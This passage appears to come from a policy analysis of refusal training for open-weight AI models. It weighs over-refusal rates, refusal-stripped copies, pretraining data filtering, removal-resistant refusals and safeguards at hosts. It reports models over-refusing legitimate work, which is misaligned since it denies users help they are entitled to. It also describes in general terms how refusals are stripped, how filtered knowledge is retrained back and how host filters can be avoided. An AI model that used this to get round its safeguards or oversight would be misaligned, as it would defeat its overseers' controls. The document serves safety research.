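Kimi K2.6 refused so often that it would be nearly useless for this work. By contrast, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 refused almost no requests, whether legitimate or harmful. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super did well at both answering legitimate requests and refusing harmful ones, although it refused only 6.8% of an intermediate group of prompts about dangerous toxins and pathogens that had a plausible research purpose. The models were tested through online services, whose filters may have caused some of the refusals.

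Even a low refusal rate matters when an AI agent works through many steps, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If each of 20 steps independently had a 2.6% chance of refusal, the rate for Qwen3 Next, the agent would fail to finish about 41% of the time. In practice, refusals cluster on particular subjects, so some projects would run smoothly while others stopped at the same step every time.

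Other professions have much the same problem, but there is less data on them. A defence lawyer may need to understand how a fraud worked, and a doctor may need to know which doses kill. A novelist may ask a model to speak as a villain, as many trick prompts also do. Neuwinger and colleagues found that wrapping harmless requests in the wording of known trick prompts raised refusals to 56.0% for gpt-oss-20b and 31.1% for Qwen3.5-27B. That wording is much stranger than most fiction, so writers are probably refused less often.

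Moderators and extremism researchers have to show a model the hateful text they want it to classify or explain. Al Hasan and Biswas tested Llama-3.1-8B using a collection of hateful and harmless statements about different groups. The model refused 16.32% of the benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people, compared with 8.61% overall. The burden therefore falls partly on groups the training was presumably meant to protect.

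The evidence is mixed, but speakers of languages with little safety data seem to lose more from poor answers and weak protection than from extra refusals. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused close to half of benign prompts in both English and African languages, and gave more off-target or incoherent answers in the African languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models still answered harmless requests in languages with little safety data but refused fewer harmful ones. People who speak to a model instead of typing may have more trouble with refusals. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests audio models on queries that only seem harmful, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them.

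### Who decides what people may ask

Some critics would object to refusals even if they inconvenienced users very little. The programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann objects to a few companies setting the limits, and Michigan Public quotes his view that giving unrestricted models only to the powerful "will lock in power structure forever". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes the related argument that an AI can truly be the user's property only if its weights are open, because companies lend out closed models under their own rules. He compares users of open models to free yeomen and users of closed ones to serfs.

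Ownership is a good argument for letting people remove refusals, but not for releasing models without them. A car with a seat belt alarm still belongs to the driver, who can disconnect the alarm. Alexander's argument is about open weights in general, and he stays neutral on whether governments should restrict them.

Defenders of refusals can also reply that every developer makes choices for its users. A company that trains a model to comply with every request has decided that the person in a photograph gets no say in whether someone uses the model to make a nude image of them. Users can also choose among developers, whose models refuse biology requests at different rates.

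These replies work less well when the refusals have nothing to do with safety. Refusing to write a poem praising Tibetan independence, one of the prompts Sokhansanj used, doesn't protect anyone from violence. Being able to choose another model also helps little if the major developers' models all refuse the same things. People who can't alter a model, or don't know that altered copies exist, are in practice limited to the developer's default.

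Some developers have largely accepted the objection. When the French company Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it said the version tuned to follow instructions had no moderation mechanisms. Nous Research, an American company that adapts other developers' open-weight models, describes its Hermes models as neutrally aligned, meaning they are supposed to follow the user's values instead of the company's. Whoever builds a product on such a model has to add any limits, and many small builders add none.

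A model can have a low refusal rate even if its developer doesn't oppose refusals on principle. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused as few of the harmful biology prompts as Mistral Large 3, though neither Meta nor DeepSeek is known for shipping models without refusals.

### Harmless users who switch to stripped copies

A user who keeps getting mistaken refusals can reword the requests, try another released model or get a copy with the refusals stripped out. The last option most weakens the case for refusal training, because the user also loses the helpful refusals and, as Fafuła's stock-market test suggested, the model's behaviour may change in other ways too.

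The published evidence that mistaken refusals lead people to use stripped models is indirect, because none of it follows a person from a mistaken refusal to a stripped model. Michigan Public reports that several accounts on X said they used stripped models to generate pornography, and the forum members Lin and colleagues studied often wanted erotic role-play. Many developers deliberately train their models to refuse such requests, so reducing mistaken refusals wouldn't bring these users back unless developers also changed their rules.

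The case for a large effect has two weaknesses. Stripped copies made up only about 2% of downloads in 2025, so either few people are annoyed enough by refusals to want one, or few of those who are bother to get one. Users can also switch to a better-calibrated model. A biologist refused by Kimi K2.6 could use GLM-5 or Nemotron 3 Super, which refused almost none of the benign prompts and most of the clearly harmful ones. Switching sacrifices little safety, but it works only in fields where such a model exists and users know about it.

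Researchers could use public download counts to test whether over-refusal drives people to stripped copies. If it does, the stripped copies of gpt-oss-20b should have more downloads, relative to the original, than those of Gemma 4, which refuses far fewer harmless requests. The comparison would need to allow for differences in how well removal works on each model and in who uses each model.

### The break-even

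In the invented example used earlier to value refusals, they prevented 6,192 units of harm. Suppose that the same model also receives 10 million legitimate requests and wrongly refuses 1% of them. If B is the harm prevented, L the number of legitimate requests and r the share wrongly refused, the two sides balance when each mistake costs:

**break-even cost = B / (L × r)**

Here the break-even harm per mistaken refusal is 6,192 / 100,000, or about 0.06 units, where one unit is the harm done by an average casual misuse. Refusals are therefore worthwhile if a mistaken refusal does less than about a sixteenth as much harm as a casual misuse. If a casual misuse does £100 of damage, the break-even is £6.19, or about 19 minutes for someone whose time is worth £20 an hour. Rewording a question takes much less time than that, but losing an afternoon's work or failing to close off a weakness during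 an attack does much more harm.

The 1% figure matters a great deal, but it can't be taken directly from the measured rates, which apply only to requests that look harmful. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that 2% of legitimate requests, or 200,000, look harmful. The table applies the WildGuard rates to these requests and assumes for simplicity that each model prevents the same 6,192 units.

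| Model | Legitimate requests wrongly refused | Break-even cost of each | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 15,000 | 0.41 units | about 2 hours |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34,000 | 0.18 units | about 55 minutes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90,200 | 0.07 units | about 21 minutes |

On these figures, refusals do more good than harm if most wrongly refused users reword the question, even with gpt-oss-20b. The margin shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions. If three quarters of refused casual misusers found help elsewhere, the harm prevented would fall to 2,592 units, and the break-even for gpt-oss-20b would fall to under nine minutes. With 100 million legitimate requests and 1% of them wrongly refused, the original break-even of 19 minutes would fall to less than two.

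Refusals can differ greatly in how much they burden users, and an average can hide this. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses a five-step scale for the severity of a refusal. At the second step, the model may decline the exact request but offer a useful safe alternative, which may barely inconvenience the user. At the fifth, it refuses even safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation. A developer could therefore reduce the total burden by making refusals milder, without making them rarer.

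The push towards stripped copies would reduce the benefit of refusals. If demand from annoyed legitimate users made these copies easier to find, and the share of refused casual misusers who got help elsewhere rose from 25% to 35%, refusals would prevent 720 fewer units. The original break-even would fall modestly, from 0.062 to 0.055 units. Only a much larger shift, or serious harm to the people who switched, would reverse the result.

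Developers usually have to decide whether to add refusal training to a model that already has some. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models further on refusals and on helpful answers to harmless requests, then taught them to prefer the better of their own replies. On the HarmBench set, the share of harmful requests that Olmo-3-7B answered fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. If Olmo received 10,000 harmful requests and 200,000 of these harmless ones, the added training would make it refuse 1,860 more of the harmful requests and 34,200 more of the harmless ones, or about 18 additional wrong refusals for each additional correct one. Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.0% of the harmful requests instead of 15.9%, and its refusals of the harmless ones rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%, which for the same mix of requests is about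 1.2 additional wrong refusals for each additional correct one.

However, Llama's score on a test of school mathematics problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, which Neuwinger and colleagues attribute to aggressive training and possibly to the quality of the general examples they mixed in. A loss like this affects people who never see a refusal. If it made even 1% of the 10 million legitimate answers worse by 0.06 units each, it would cancel the whole benefit in the example.

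## Removing the dangerous knowledge, or making refusals harder to remove

Extra refusal training can make a model worse at ordinary work, as the fall in Llama's mathematics score suggests, and anyone with the weights can still undo it. Developers can also limit what a misuser gets from an open-weight model by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it from the start, or by building refusals that are harder to remove.

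The chance that a refused person gets the same help from a copy of the model with its refusals removed is a × b, where a is the chance that they get a working copy and b is the chance that the copy then helps. Making refusals harder to remove would lower a, because fewer people could make such a copy. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data lowers b, because the copy can't provide knowledge the model never learned.

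### How developers filter training data

The developer first chooses a subject to remove and decides what it covers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, chose knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They worked with a fairly harmless stand-in, an existing collection of 24,453 documents on neighbouring areas of biology.

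The developer then has to find similar text among hundreds of millions of documents. Examining each one closely would take too much computing power, so O'Brien and colleagues screened them in two stages. A language model drew up a list of keywords from the collection, and a simple program searched every document for them. More than 90% of the documents contained too few keywords to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then judged whether each flagged document was really about the subject. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

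Any such filter can be too strict, so that the model loses useful biology, or too loose, so that it still learns some of the subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that even short passages can teach a model something, as when OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their classifier read the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens damaged the model's biology less than removing whole documents.

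After filtering the training data, the developer trains the model on the rest. To measure the effect, researchers also train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data and compare the two on the removed subject, related subjects and everything else. They then try to teach the filtered model the removed subject, because anyone with the weights could do the same.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For another, a strong filter dropped every document the keyword search flagged, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used more scientific and instructional text. A weaker filter used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase, and dropped only 5.0% there.

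The researchers tested the models with expert-written multiple-choice questions about biology that overlaps with weapons work. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed every question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

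On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

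The filtered models differed most from the others when the researchers tried to restore the removed knowledge. Safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred further training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. Filtering should therefore survive the routine business fine-tuning that can accidentally weaken refusals.

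O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of undoing the filter at under $100. That estimate is based on 10,000 steps being enough, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the models were still resistant at that point, so the cost is higher by an unknown amount. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good training material could be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Experts had already assembled the documents used in their test, as part of a project that cost more than $200,000. Nobody has measured how much harder it would be to assemble genuinely dangerous material.

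Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. One test used 1,000 questions designed so that a non-expert would find them easy with a particular passage but couldn't answer them without it. Filtered models answered well when the prompt included the passage, while models with circuit breaking mostly did not. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but none of the defences held when the testers combined several kinds of attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document has less need of a model, though the model could still explain it to them.

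The models were also weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original biology test, so it had only modest knowledge to remove. They didn't train the models to chat or use tools, and the questions tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a project.

### Larger models and stronger methods

Later studies examined how well filtering works as models grow, although most of their models were smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering worked better on the larger models. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

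A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still learn it quickly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested a way to slow this down. The researchers filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to run one training step in reverse after every 50 ordinary steps, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to train on before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

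Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, left viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models. These models learn patterns in amino acid sequences, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. The filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The loss on viral tasks grew with model size. Most of it came from a single family of viruses, so the average overstates the filter's effect on the others.

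| Study | Model | What was left out | Result of teaching it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | Language, 1 billion | Medicine | Caught up after 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and reversed steps | Language, 1 billion | Medicine | Caught up after 2.09 million tokens |
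| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion | Viral proteins | Caught up within 1.4 billion tokens |

The protein figure isn't comparable with the others, because a token there is usually a single amino acid. Restoring the lost ability took less than $80 of computing time, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not by itself a robust safeguard for these models. Their tests measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Much of the relevant data is already public, which removes the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues were counting on.

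The results of the two language-model studies differ by a factor of more than 3,000, probably because the studies measured different things. Predicting medical articles depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly. Learning to answer questions about particular facts takes longer. Some of Glarou and Jaggi's results fit this explanation. Their largest model trained with reversed steps was still worse than the filter-only model at medical questions after about 16 million tokens, though it had caught up at predicting articles long before.

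The reversed steps multiplied the training needed by about 20, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The gain grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to about twentyfold in the largest. The filter on its own became no harder to undo as the models grew, taking 0.13 million tokens in the smallest model and 0.10 million in the largest, which had nine times as many parameters. A filter can therefore leave a larger gap in a larger model without making the gap harder to fill. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and none of these experiments used a model close to that size.

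Filtering gives everyone, including vaccine researchers, a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to avoid this by confining that knowledge to separate modules of the model during training. The developer can then switch a module off, or delete its weights before publishing. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that the aim is to limit dangerous abilities while letting trusted users keep them. A virology laboratory could use the full model through a hosted service while the public downloaded a version without that module.

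A single training run can produce all the versions, according to a newsletter from AE Studio, which carried out the research with Anthropic. The newsletter adds that the work is at an early stage, has reached 5 billion parameters and is not yet part of any production model. An AE Studio press release says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the approach as promising in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models. AE Studio helped develop the method, and Amodei's endorsement isn't evidence that it would withstand attempts to teach the knowledge back.

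### Subjects a model can do without

Filtering training data suits biological weapons fairly well because the harm depends on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Most users would never notice it was missing, and a general understanding of the world doesn't supply it. Some other weapons knowledge has the same features.

Filtering is much less suited to hacking. A model that writes and repairs software already has much of the skill needed to find and exploit a flaw. A filter could remove manuals on attack techniques, but security teams use the same manuals, and a capable model might work out some of their contents from ordinary programming text. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the broader question of whether models can assemble dangerous abilities from harmless data. If they can, larger models may need much more extensive filtering.

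Removing dangerous knowledge hardly applies to fraud and harassment. Writing a convincing scam message takes the same abilities as writing a good sales letter, and writing a threat takes no special knowledge, so removing these abilities would mean removing the model's ability to write.

Much of what a violent attacker might ask for is also general information. In Hadley's terrorism pilot, models refused most requests about explosives but complied with most requests about secrecy and planning. A filter would probably help most with explosives, where refusals are already strongest, and little with planning. This overlap with refusals matters less in a copy whose refusals have been removed.

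Toxic or abusive behaviour is a more surprising failure, since developers could in principle filter out abusive text. Some researchers have tried this as part of safety pretraining, which shapes a model's initial training data to build in good behaviour from the start. O'Brien and colleagues describe two such studies from 2025, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Both found that models trained on cleaned data and then taught to refuse were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen the bad material. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further training.

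O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this happens because knowledge differs from inclination. A model can't state a fact it never learned, but it doesn't need rare facts to be rude or willing to help with a crime. It may also need to have seen abuse to recognise it and decline to produce it. This explanation fits the results, but no single experiment has compared the two kinds of filtering in otherwise identical models.

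### What developers say they filter

Many developers say they filter training data. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the models with filtered training data. They describe filtering as the usual safeguard for open biological models, and name Evo 2, whose training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms such as animals and plants, and ESM3-open, whose training data excludes many viral proteins.

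For general language models, it is hard to tell from these statements how much dangerous knowledge the developer removed. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed them in 2025, no leading developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific than many, but it mostly describes removing sexual content and personal data, which does not address knowledge about weapons. The developer says its future filters will look for individual harms.

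Anthropic has published more research on the subject than most companies, although it doesn't release its leading models' weights. Its researchers reported in August 2025 that filtering could reduce a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi, who works there, followed this with the token-level study. This research doesn't show how thoroughly any company filters the training data for the models it sells or gives away.

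Outsiders can check data filtering only indirectly. A low score on a biology test may mean that the developer filtered the training data, that the model is poor at science, or that it is refusing to answer. Testers could rule out refusal by using a copy with its refusal training removed. To separate the other two explanations, they would need an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, and a developer has little reason to build one at full size.

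### Stable Diffusion 2

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, is an early example of what users do when a developer filters a new model but an unfiltered predecessor is already public. Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022, after using an automatic classifier to screen adult images out of the training data. Many users complained that the new version drew people badly, and within weeks the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Much of the hobbyist community still stayed with the slightly older version 1.5 and kept building altered models from it.

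The filter therefore seems to have done little to prevent misuse, because anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1.5, which Stability AI could not remove from people's computers. In the value formula, m (the chance that a person would have found the same help if the developer had never released the model) was close to 1.

Other changes make the episode hard to interpret. Version 2.0 also had a new component for reading prompts, which made it worse at imitating named artists, and many complaints were about that. Some people who stayed with version 1.5 only wanted better portraits, or had already built tools around it. The filter may have put them off by damaging ordinary pictures of people, which would be a harm to legitimate users and not evidence that misusers turned to the older version. Nobody can tell from this episode how many people would have made abusive images with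 version 2.0 if it had been able to produce them.

The case is a poor guide to filtering when the new model can do something its predecessors cannot. Version 2.0 was not a big enough improvement to make people give up what version 1.5 could do. If a filtered language model were far better at science than any earlier open model, an older unfiltered one would be a weak substitute for the help the filtered model lacked. The filter would then hold back only the additional ability, and only until another developer published an equally capable model without a filter.

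### Refusals built to resist removal

Safety pretraining has not yet produced refusals that last. Other researchers try to strengthen refusals after pretraining, but many of their methods have not held up. O'Brien and colleagues did not test one well-known defence, partly because earlier evaluations had found that it resisted further training poorly and made the model less fluent.

The most extensive recent comparison is *INSEP* (2026), by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Common ways of stripping refusals depend on a recognisable signal inside the model that separates requests it treats as harmful from the rest. INSEP trains the model to blur this signal while still refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The researchers applied INSEP and six published defences to eight open-weight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, then tested each against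 five attacks.

Counting harmful answers alone would make some broken models look safe, because a model that produces gibberish gives no harmful help. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined several measures:

**score = (1 − harm) × worst behaviour measure × share of general knowledge kept**

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model complies with harmful requests after an attack, averaged over the five attacks. The behaviour measures are the share of replies that make sense, the share that answer the question, and the share of harmless prompts the model doesn't refuse. Only the worst of the three counts, so rarely refusing harmless prompts can't make up for incoherent replies.

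On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP's average harm was about 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the undefended model. Under the attack that worked best on each, harm was 0.17 with INSEP and 0.85 without a defence. Across all eight models, INSEP's average score, where higher is better, was 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the best rival defence and 0.47 for no defence. Each of the six rivals scored lower than the undefended model on at least one of the eight. One rival cut harm almost to zero on a small Llama model, but the model then refused 86% of harmless test prompts.

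These results come from the researchers who designed both the defence and the score. INSEP's training also prepared it for the kind of attack used in one of the five tests, and the rival methods had no equivalent preparation. When the researchers tuned the rivals' settings, some improved a great deal, but on Qwen2.5-7B the best of them still scored lower than INSEP did against the attack that weakened it most.

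Brugere and colleagues left the more important cases untested. They did not examine what happens when someone trains the model further on harmful examples, which can also remove refusals, or when an attacker adapts to the defence. They say that INSEP makes one class of attack harder but won't stop every attacker. They also published no defended models, so outside researchers would have to rebuild one to attack it. The experiments don't show whether the refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning by a business, so it is too early to count INSEP as protection for the customers of companies that adapt a model.

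If INSEP stopped 95% of the people who tried to strip a model of its refusals, the other 5% could still share their copies, and they would probably include the few people who publish most of the popular ones. INSEP could make more difference by defeating automated tools like the one behind the surge in new stripped models in late 2025. Publishing might then return to a smaller group of specialists, who would take longer and produce worse copies. That could hinder casual misusers, but only until somebody updated the tools.

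If refusals were hard to remove, over-refusal would do more harm. Legitimate users who now switch to a copy with the refusals removed would have to accept the developer's mistaken refusals or choose another model, and the complaint that refusal training restricts freedom would be much stronger. A developer should therefore reduce mistaken refusals before making refusals harder to remove. INSEP partly addresses this problem, because it trains the model to keep the original's correct refusals and adds no new ones.

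### Whether filtering can replace refusals

Casper recommends filtering because it still works after someone removes the refusals. Refusals may seem redundant on the filtered subject, since a model without knowledge of a weapon can't reveal any.

But removing knowledge from a model doesn't teach it to say that it doesn't know. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, filtered models with basic chat training gave confident, wrong answers instead of saying that they lacked medical knowledge. They suggested, for example, that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. A wrong answer is better than a right one when someone asks how to build a weapon, but a student with an innocent question about an infection would also get a wrong answer, and might believe it.

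Rathi and Radford then taught the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token filtering refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering may help because the model only has to notice that a subject is unfamiliar. If so, the model may struggle to tell two unfamiliar subjects apart. The filtered models did poorly when Rathi and Radford tested whether they could tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train such a model to discuss one missing subject and decline another.

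Filtering and refusals can therefore support each other. A model that never learned about a dangerous subject can still find a document on it if it has a web browser, and a refusal is then one of the few things in the weights that could stop it from explaining the document. Someone who has removed the refusals gets past this protection, but it may still stop a casual misuser who runs the model as released.

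The two methods also prevent different harms. In the invented example used to value refusals, refusal training prevented 6,192 of 28,900 units of harm, but none of the 10,000 from organised groups. Suppose half of the organised groups' harm depended on one narrow subject, and filtering that subject out of the model prevented 60% of that half. Filtering would then prevent 3,000 units, and the two methods together would prevent 9,192, or about 32% of the total, compared with 21% for refusal training alone. The 60% figure applies only if the groups can't get equivalent help from another model. If an unfiltered rival were available, as version 1.5 was for users of Stable Diffusion, filtering could prevent almost none of this harm.

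Refusal training and filtering can't replace each other. A model trained on data with no information about pathogens would still write threats and fraudulent messages on request if it hadn't been trained to refuse. Filtering is needed because a committed group could otherwise get whatever the model had learned about weapons from a copy with its refusals removed.

A developer that filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data might be able to use refusals more sparingly. Models such as Kimi K2.6, which refused most benign protein research prompts, may refuse a whole field because their developers want to be sure of catching the dangerous questions. If the model lacked the dangerous knowledge, the developer could let it answer ordinary questions in the field. This would work only if filtering left the model's knowledge of ordinary biology intact. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models,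 filtering out medical documents hurt performance on biology questions far more than on general ones. Nobody has tested whether biologists would be better off with a filtered model that refuses less.

A developer has to choose which subjects to filter out of the training data before pretraining starts, and properly covering one it missed would mean training a new model. But it can add refusals in the weeks before release, when testers find a problem nobody had foreseen. Companies that adapt other developers' models, or that lack the money to pretrain their own, can't filter what a model has already learned, so refusal training is often the only one of the two methods they can use.

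## Safeguards outside the model: classifiers, hosts and repositories

Refusal training and data filtering both change the weights, so every downloaded copy starts with whatever protection they give. After release, other companies also handle an open-weight model, such as the repository that stores it and the host that serves it to customers. Some researchers think safeguards against misuse mainly belong with those companies.

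### Why a model can't judge alone

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. To be sure of refusing every phishing request, the model would have to refuse to write emails.

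They make the same argument about biology and disinformation. Most of a would-be attacker's biology questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. On disinformation, they cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts did 50 times as much damage as false ones. A propagandist could therefore ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

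This argument would apply even if nobody could remove a model's refusals, because a misuser only has to leave out the context. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences placed where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. With defences there, open and closed releases may not differ much in safety, and researchers should compare them separately for each kind of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor see one possible advantage in closed models, that the company can monitor requests, so they want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

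Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for refusals when content is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they think refusing all requests for nude images can be a worthwhile tradeoff. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees that many safeguards belong outside the model but objects to blanket claims that safety is or isn't a model property.

A classifier that reads one request has no more context than the model, so being outside the weights doesn't help it recognise a phishing email. The argument for safeguards outside the model therefore favours controls with extra information, such as a customer's past requests. It is also weaker for AI agents than for the chatbots of 2024, because an agent that builds the fake login page, writes the email and sends it has the whole scam in its context, unless the misuser splits the work between sessions.

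| Control | What it can see | Whom it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier published with the weights | The current request and reply | Users of products whose builders run it | Whoever runs the model leaves it out |
| Filters and account checks at a host | Requests, replies and the account behind them | Casual users, and repeat misusers over time | Customers change host or run the model themselves |
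| Repository rules | Files, labels, descriptions and publishers | People looking for a ready-made copy | Publishers reword the description or post elsewhere |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Who rents the computers, and how many | People who need a very large model and fear being identified | Smaller models run at home, and false identities hide the renter |

### What a host can learn from an account

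Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to detect misuse afterwards than to judge each request as it arrives. For example, suppose a host handles a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier flags 30% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 30 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, so blocking everything it flags would mostly hurt innocent customers.

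Suppose the host looks at whole accounts, each with 100 requests. A harmless customer will have about one flag, and somebody who sends only harmful requests will have about 30. If staff review every account with ten or more flags, they will catch nearly all such misusers and hardly any harmless customers. In practice, some harmless customers will be flagged far more often than others. A security teacher might set off the classifier every day, but a person reviewing the account could probably tell that the customer was a teacher.

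Account history does little to help a host stop someone who asks only once. It works best against heavy users, whom refusals hinder least. But a heavy user can leave the host and use a copy of the model with its refusal training removed, where nobody monitors their requests.

Monitoring by a closed host has had at least one recent success. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and attributes their discovery partly to Anthropic's control of the system Claude runs on. A company hosting an open-weight model could do the same. The case doesn't show how much misuse Anthropic missed, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring worked.

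Hosts' filters make the same mistakes as refusals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about misuse of Google's models for hacking, explains that harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive ones, so it is hard to block one without blocking the other. Checking every conversation with a second language model is also expensive. The paper studies probes, small classifiers that read signals inside the main model as it runs. A host running an open-weight model could build probes too, because it has the weights.

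After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading hosted models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. An attacker can also avoid a host's filters by running an open-weight model themselves, and the refusals trained into the model are then the only obstacle left.

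### Why hosts may not add safeguards

Many companies can serve the same open-weight model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* mentions cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, and says that competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing. Hosts in such a market have an obvious reason to cut a filter that uses extra computing power, and they may lose customers to other hosts if the filter blocks requests by mistake.

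The same model can therefore have different safeguards depending on which company hosts it. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 on its developer's service, which had a filter, and through another company, which had none. The model reasoned before answering only on the developer's service, so any difference in behaviour can't be attributed to the filter alone. The test does show that a customer could get Kimi K3 without a filter by choosing another host.

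Hosts also use privacy as a selling point. In 2026 Baseten, which hosts open-weight models, announced a service through Microsoft that stores no prompts or responses. A hospital may need such a service, but the host then has no past conversations to review. The host could still screen each conversation as it happens, and the business customer could keep its own records.

Other hosts, such as the browser-based service that SC Media described, sell the absence of refusals.

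Cloud companies that rent out computers know less than hosts that serve a model. They know who pays and how many machines the customer uses, but they usually don't look at what the machines are doing. Identity checks could still matter for the largest models. Kimi K3's official weights use about four bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or roughly 1.4 terabytes in total. Holding them in memory would take about 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, so almost anyone who wants to run a copy without its refusal training has to rent. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes in the same format and runs on a laptop, without a cloud company.

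People who rent computing power can get around identity checks by using stolen identities, buying through a reseller or going to a country with laxer rules. The checks might therefore deter a nervous amateur but only inconvenience an organised group. They also reduce privacy for people who chose open weights because they didn't want a company to know what they were doing.

### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

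Hugging Face had no suitable content policy in 2022, when a YouTuber uploaded a chatbot he had trained on posts from the message board 4chan. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but said the model might stay if its maker added warnings and switched off the interactive demo and one-click deployment. Researchers could then still download the file, but less technical people would find it harder to use.

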